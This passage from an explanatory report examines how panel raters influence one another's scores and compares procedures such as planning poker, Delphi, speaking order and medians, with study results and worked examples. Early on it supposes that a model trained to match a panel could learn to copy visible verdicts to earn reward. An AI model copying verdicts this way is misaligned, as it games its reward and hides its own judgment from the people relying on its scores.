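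Newer judges may be less affected by other opinions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found bandwagon bias, a shift toward whatever the majority supposedly prefers, in five typed decision models but in none of the ordinary 2026 LLM judges it tested. Appeals to authority still affected both kinds of judge. Most of the judges in the other experiments are older, so current models may not shift by the same amount.

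Training could also give a model a habit of agreeing with other raters, even though it has nothing at stake when it scores. If a developer rewards the model for matching a panel's verdict and leaves the other judges' verdicts in the prompt, the model can easily earn the reward by copying them. It might then keep copying visible verdicts after training.

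## Procedures that protect independent scores, and how to test them

A developer can stop one model's scores from influencing another model by leaving those scores out of the second model's prompt. Panel members usually need to talk to each other, and they can't forget a score once they have heard it. So a panel has to control when they learn one another's scores and what they can do afterwards. None of the common procedures blocks all four processes.

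| Procedure | What it blocks or weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Written scores before discussion | Anchoring, learning and pressure, until discussion starts | Exaggerated first scores, and all four processes during discussion |
| Simultaneous reveal | Anchoring, learning and pressure, until the reveal | All four processes if raters can then revise |
| Delphi method | Pressure | Anchoring on the group's average, learning, exaggeration |
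| Reasons before numbers | Anchoring on stated scores | Learning from reasons, pressure, selective use of information |
| Random or junior-first speaking order | A standing advantage for senior members | Anchoring on and learning from whoever speaks first, bargaining |
| Private final scores | Pressure at the last step | Anchoring, learning, exaggeration |
| Median or trimmed mean | Exaggeration, though trimming does so only partly | Anchoring, learning, pressure |

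### Written scores before discussion

Each rater writes down a score and gives it to an administrator before anyone discusses the item. This keeps raters from anchoring on each other's scores, though a rater who plans to bargain can still write down an exaggerated one. Writing a score down may also weaken later influence. Deutsch and Gerard's students followed the others' wrong answers much less often if they had first written down their own, and in the ICML trial, where reviewers had already scored, the choice of who opened the discussion made no detectable difference. However, raters may also cling to a first score that was wrong.

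The benefit depends on what the administrator does with the scores. *The ABC of panel scoring*, a blog post by an academic with long experience of committees, warns that showing a panel the average of its advance scores may influence the debate that follows. The average can also mislead if only specialists score each application, because a field with two harsh specialists would look weaker before the discussion than a field with two enthusiastic ones. These warnings come from experience and from Roumbanis's observations of Swedish panels, and no trial has tested them directly. A cautious administrator could withhold the scores until the panel has discussed each application's strengths and weaknesses.

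### Simultaneous reveal and planning poker

Software teams use planning poker to estimate how much work a task will take. *Know when to hold 'em, know when to fold 'em* (Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2006) describes the steps. Someone presents the task, the team discusses it, and each developer privately chooses an estimate, typically by picking a numbered card. Everyone reveals their estimates together. The developers with the lowest and highest estimates explain their reasoning, and the team agrees on one figure.

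If A, B and C choose 4, 5 and 7 days, A's 4 can't have affected C's 7. But once the cards are revealed, any of the four processes can affect the agreed figure. Asking A and C to explain their estimates brings out what they know, but it could also lead developers who dislike giving explanations to pick a card near the one they expect from others.

Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold compared planning poker with other methods in two companies. In the table below, a positive error means tasks took longer than estimated, and a negative error means they took less time.

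| Company and method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| UK, unstructured group discussion | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| UK, planning poker | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| Norway, one expert's estimate | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Norway, planning poker | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The estimate for the typical task was exactly right under every method. Planning poker had a larger mean error in both companies, but the errors were in opposite directions. The two studies also calculated errors differently. The UK study divided by the actual time, so estimating two days for a one-day task counted as −1, while estimating one day for a two-day task counted as only 0.5.

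The UK team used unstructured discussion for two releases and then planning poker for the next two, so the work or the team's experience may have changed in between. The Norwegian team used planning poker for half of its tasks. Developers deleted so much existing code during those tasks that they probably spent some of their time simplifying it, which could explain why some tasks took longer than estimated.

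Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007), in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, report a more favourable comparison. The team's agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than a mechanical combination of the same developers' first estimates, and about as accurate as single experts' estimates for the other tasks. This is evidence that the discussion after the reveal was useful, but neither company tested whether revealing estimates simultaneously was better than speaking in turn.

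The case for simultaneous reveal in planning poker therefore rests mostly on argument. The argument is strong for the first estimates, and the fall in unanimous votes after the FDA switched to simultaneous voting is consistent with it. In *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends eliminating sequential voting, but bases this on interviews with 30 committee members.

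### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Each panellist answers a questionnaire anonymously.
2. A facilitator tells everyone the group's average answer. In the classical version, panellists whose answers lie outside the middle half may also have to give reasons, which the facilitator passes on without names.
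3. Panellists revise their answers privately. The facilitator repeats the second and third steps until the answers stop changing much, which usually takes two or three rounds.
4. The facilitator takes the mean or median of the last round as the result.

Panellists can disagree, or change their minds, without losing face. But C can still anchor on the group's average or treat it as evidence, and answers generally converge over the rounds. *Delphi Critique* argues that the method produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Rowe and Wright themselves suspect that feeding back averages alone may encourage the group pressure the method is meant to prevent, and they advise against adding rounds to force agreement.

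Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than averaging independent estimates, two in which it was less accurate and two with no real difference. Compared with ordinary group meetings, Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two, and in one more the result depended on the task. The count of 12 overstates the evidence, because only five of those studies reported significant improvement over the rounds, and two of the five may have used the same data. The other seven gave weaker or conditional support.

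Improvement over rounds also doesn't prove that feedback helped, because people may improve just by thinking again. Some studies included control groups who re-estimated without feedback, and these groups did as well as the Delphi groups or better. In most of this research, the only feedback participants saw was averages. In an experiment of their own, Rowe and Wright compared no feedback, feedback of averages and feedback of reasons, and accuracy improved most with reasons. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

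In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods. The groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. In nominal groups, members estimated alone, discussed their estimates and then estimated alone again. In prediction markets, they bought and sold bets on the answer.

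| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the average of its members' first estimates. The setting favored ordinary meetings because the students had no boss in the room. But participants had little information to share in discussion, because Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their answers.

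### Reasons before numbers

A panel can discuss an application's merits while keeping all scores hidden. One member can then learn that the proposed trial has no control group without learning that another gave it a 4. Hiding the scores removes the number that would act as an anchor, although a member who calls an application "outstanding" nearly states a score. Members can still defer to a senior colleague or mention only the facts that help their side.

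The closest trial comes from Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*. People in 60 groups of four each estimated quantities alone, then discussed them with their group in a chatroom. The researchers randomly assigned half the groups to share their first estimates and combine them however they liked, and the other half to break the problem into parts and calculate a new answer. For example, to estimate the number of steps inside a monument, a group might compare it to a 20-storey building and guess the number of steps per floor.

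Groups that reasoned through the problem made modestly smaller errors (Cohen's d = 0.26, p = 0.04), and the difference may come from this particular way of reasoning. Participants had also written down estimates beforehand, and the reasoning groups were free to mention them. In a further experiment, the method improved accuracy more when people used it in a group than when they used it alone.

It is unclear how far this applies to scoring. A panel can split an application into feasibility, importance and cost, but it can't calculate the right score from those parts the way it can multiply floors by steps. Song and colleagues also found that hiding scores increased the average error of language-model panels, though those judges had opposing roles and were already scoring too low.

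### Speaking order

If panel members must state their scores in turn, drawing lots for the order stops one person from always going first. If each later rater moves halfway to the first score, the mean in the running example is 4.67, 5.17 or 6.17, depending on whether A, B or C goes first. These average 5.33, the mean of the private scores, so random order is fair over many applications. But each applicant gets only one draw, which can change their mean score by up to 1.5 points.

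Under a junior-first rule, the least senior member speaks before anyone they might feel obliged to agree with. This removes one source of pressure. But if the others move toward the first score, the rule gives the most weight to the person with the least experience. A junior member who already knows what the chair wants may still go along with it. Senior members who speak last may be less affected by what they hear, since high-status reviewers revised their scores less often in the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues.

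The case for having junior raters speak first rests on argument. *The ABC of panel scoring* supports the general concern by describing how later speakers struggle to challenge a dogmatic member who opens with strong praise. But it adds that chairs are unlikely to know in advance which order would be fairest. The ICML trial suggests that speaking order matters much less if raters have already scored in writing.

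### Private final scores and the choice of average

Nominal groups and Delphi panels both finish with private scores, so raters who changed their scores only to go along with the group can change them back, while those who were persuaded keep their new scores. Private scoring probably doesn't remove the influence of a colleague's number on raters who anchored on it.

Some evidence supports this last step. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) had groups of five agree on estimates and then let each member privately revise their own. Averages of the private revisions were more accurate overall than averages of the agreed estimates, though this depended on the question.

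Privacy also means that nobody has to defend a final score, which could strengthen anchoring. De Wilde and colleagues found weaker anchoring in groups whose members had to account for how they decided. A panel could ask for a short written reason with each final score and circulate the reasons without names. Someone outside the panel should still know who gave which score, because the skating reforms that hid judges' identities made favouritism harder to detect.

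The panel can then combine the scores using the median, which removes the reward for exaggerating. Rowe and Wright suggest the median or a trimmed mean because extreme values can distort an ordinary mean. Neither corrects for influence that has already occurred. Under the halfway rule, for example, the median is 4.5 if A goes first and 6 if C does, so the order changes the median as much as it changes the mean.

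### What a panel loses by hiding scores

Hiding scores also withholds information from raters, but a panel that averages its first scores has already counted rater A's score of 4. Showing that score to rater C only changes how much weight each opinion gets.

The change in weights can still make the mean more accurate if the least accurate raters move the most. Suppose A, B and C give scores of 4, 5 and 7 to an item that deserves a 6. If A is unsure and moves to the median of 5, the mean rises from 5.33 to 5.67, which is closer to 6. If C is unsure instead and moves to 5, the mean falls to 4.67, which is farther away.

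Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, propose a simple model of who moves. Let n be the size of the group and c the number of members a person expects to do worse than they do. The person's second estimate is then

(c / n) × (first estimate) + ((n − c) / n) × (median of the group's first estimates).

In a group of ten, someone who expects to be more accurate than two others moves 80% of the way to the median, and someone who expects to be more accurate than eight moves 20%. This improves the group's average only if confident people are more accurate, and Gürçay and colleagues cite research in which confidence and accuracy were weakly related.

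Unlike scores alone, reasons can give the panel information that none of the first scores reflected. To test whether discussion helps, Gürçay and colleagues had students estimate 16 quantities twice. Some students saw one another's first estimates and discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, then answered again privately. The others answered twice without any contact. Second estimates were significantly more accurate than first ones on 12 of the 16 questions in the discussion groups and on none in the control group.

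These figures measure individuals' errors, which can shrink without making the panel's result more accurate. If A, B and C all adopt their average of 5.33, their typical error on an item that deserves a 6 falls from 1.33 points to 0.67, but the panel's mean is still off by 0.67.

Navajas and colleagues tested the averages with 5,180 people in an auditorium. Each person first estimated eight quantities alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete data.

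The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. But one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten. Discussion reduced the bias that people's first estimates shared, but it also made the groups' answers vary more. Averaging several groups' answers cancelled much of that added variation, which a single panel can't do.

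Single groups were more accurate after discussion in the first experiment by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, in which 125 groups of four used a chatroom. On a standardised scale, the typical error was 1.18 for the average of a group's first estimates and 0.72 for its agreed answer. These groups had up to five minutes per question instead of one, which may have helped. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* reports similarly mixed results from 1,958 people in larger groups. Discussion improved the combined answer to logical problems, and either improved or made no difference to the combined answer to factual ones.

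A scoring panel might gain less from discussion, because a scale from 1 to 10 limits how wrong anyone can be. Someone who has no idea how tall the Eiffel Tower is can be wrong by a factor of ten, and discussion can correct that. But experts on a panel may have more to tell one another than strangers in an auditorium. An organisation with twelve raters could try to get the benefits of both discussion and independence by forming four separate panels of three and averaging their results. Navajas and colleagues found that the error was 26% smaller when they used revised estimates from people in different groups rather than the same number of estimates from people in the same groups.

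### Keeping both sets of scores

An organisation can record each rater's score before and after discussion to measure how much the result moved. Suppose raters A, B and C first give 4, 5 and 7, then 4, 4.5 and 5.5 after discussion. The mean has fallen by 0.67, and most of the change came from C, who moved halfway to A's score. One case means little, but a year of records could show that the panel usually moves toward the same person. If the organisation later learns how the funded projects turned out, it can check which set of scores predicted success better.

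A panel that collects scores both before and after raters see each other's should decide in advance which set will count. Otherwise, whoever runs the panel can pick the set that gives the more convenient result. Raters who know that colleagues will see their first scores may also treat those scores as starting points for negotiation.

Some of the shift would happen even without other raters. C's 7 may have been partly a slip that C would have corrected on a second look, and extreme scores are especially likely to contain such slips. When people in the auditorium experiment re-estimated questions they had not discussed, the error of the average fell by less than 3%. A panel can measure this effect by having raters score a few items twice without discussing them.

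### Testing for influence in one's own panel

Similar scores are poor evidence of influence, since two raters who never meet will both give good applications high scores. A panel can get much better evidence by randomizing part of its procedure.

The simplest test is to draw lots for who states their score first. If rater A is usually harsher than rater C, the organisation can compare the average result when A goes first with the average when C does. With enough applications, the two sets should be about equally good, so a clear difference in their results is an effect of who went first. This test can miss influence that doesn't depend on order, such as everyone moving toward the group's average.

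To measure how far later scores follow the first one, the organisation also needs a blind panel, meaning raters who score the same applications without seeing or discussing anyone's scores:

1. For each application, draw lots for who scores first and whether the next rater sees that score.
2. Have three blind raters score every application, and take their mean.
3. Among applications with the same blind mean, compare the next rater's scores after a low first score and after a high one.

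Here is an invented example in which the average application deserves a 6. The table includes only applications with a blind mean of 6.

| | Next rater's average after a first score of 4 | Next rater's average after a first score of 8 | Difference per point of first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score hidden | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| First score shown | 5.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The next rater's score rises by 0.2 for each extra point in the first score, even when that rater can't see the first score. This happens because three blind raters don't measure merit perfectly. If an application has a blind mean of 6, a first score of 4 suggests that it is slightly worse than that, and the next rater notices the same faults. An organisation that looked only at the second row would mistake this rise for influence. A larger blind panel would reduce the rise. If applications differ in merit about as much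 as raters' errors vary, the rise without any influence would be 0.2 with three blind raters and 0.1 with eight.

The hidden scores provide the correction. If each rater moves a share w of the way from their private score to the first score, then

w = (difference when shown − difference when hidden) / (1 − difference when hidden).

In the example, this is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.25. A rater who would have given a 5.6 but sees a 4 moves a quarter of the way toward it and gives a 5.2.

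Real data would be noisier. If the next rater's scores in each of the four cells had a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each cell contained 50 applications, the gap of 0.2 between the two rows would have a standard error of about 0.21. Even 200 applications per cell would barely be enough. A regression can adjust for the blind mean and use all the applications together, so an organisation wouldn't need that many with exactly the same blind mean. Small panels may still have to pool several years of data.

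The test measures how much raters move but doesn't show whether they should have moved that far. If accuracy is the only aim, a rater should move halfway toward the score of an equally reliable colleague, so a quarter of the gap is too little. To find out why raters move, the organisation would have to vary something else, such as whether colleagues can see who gave each score.

### Why a smaller spread doesn't show error

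Scores move closer together when everyone moves toward the right answer, so a fall in their variance does not by itself show that panel members have influenced one another for the worse, though panels sometimes take it as a sign of this. In the auditorium experiment, estimates became more alike within each group while the average became more accurate.

Suppose the item in the running example deserves a 6, so the mean of the private scores is off by 0.67. The halfway rule halves the gap between the highest and lowest scores whether A or C goes first, but the mean is off by 1.33 if A goes first and by 0.17 if C does.

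The average squared error of the individual scores equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. For scores of 4, 5 and 7 and a true score of 6, that is 2.00 = 0.44 + 1.56. Discussion can reduce the variance without changing the error of the mean, so a panel needs to compare its scores with an outside measure to tell whether it has become more accurate.

The best way to test scores is to compare them with a later outcome, and a weaker substitute is to have a second panel score some of the same items. Douglas Kell, a former research council chief executive, writes in a comment on *The ABC of panel scoring* that funders have often given the same proposals to two separate panels. By his account, both panels usually pick out the few best and worst proposals, but success for the rest depends entirely on which panel scores them.
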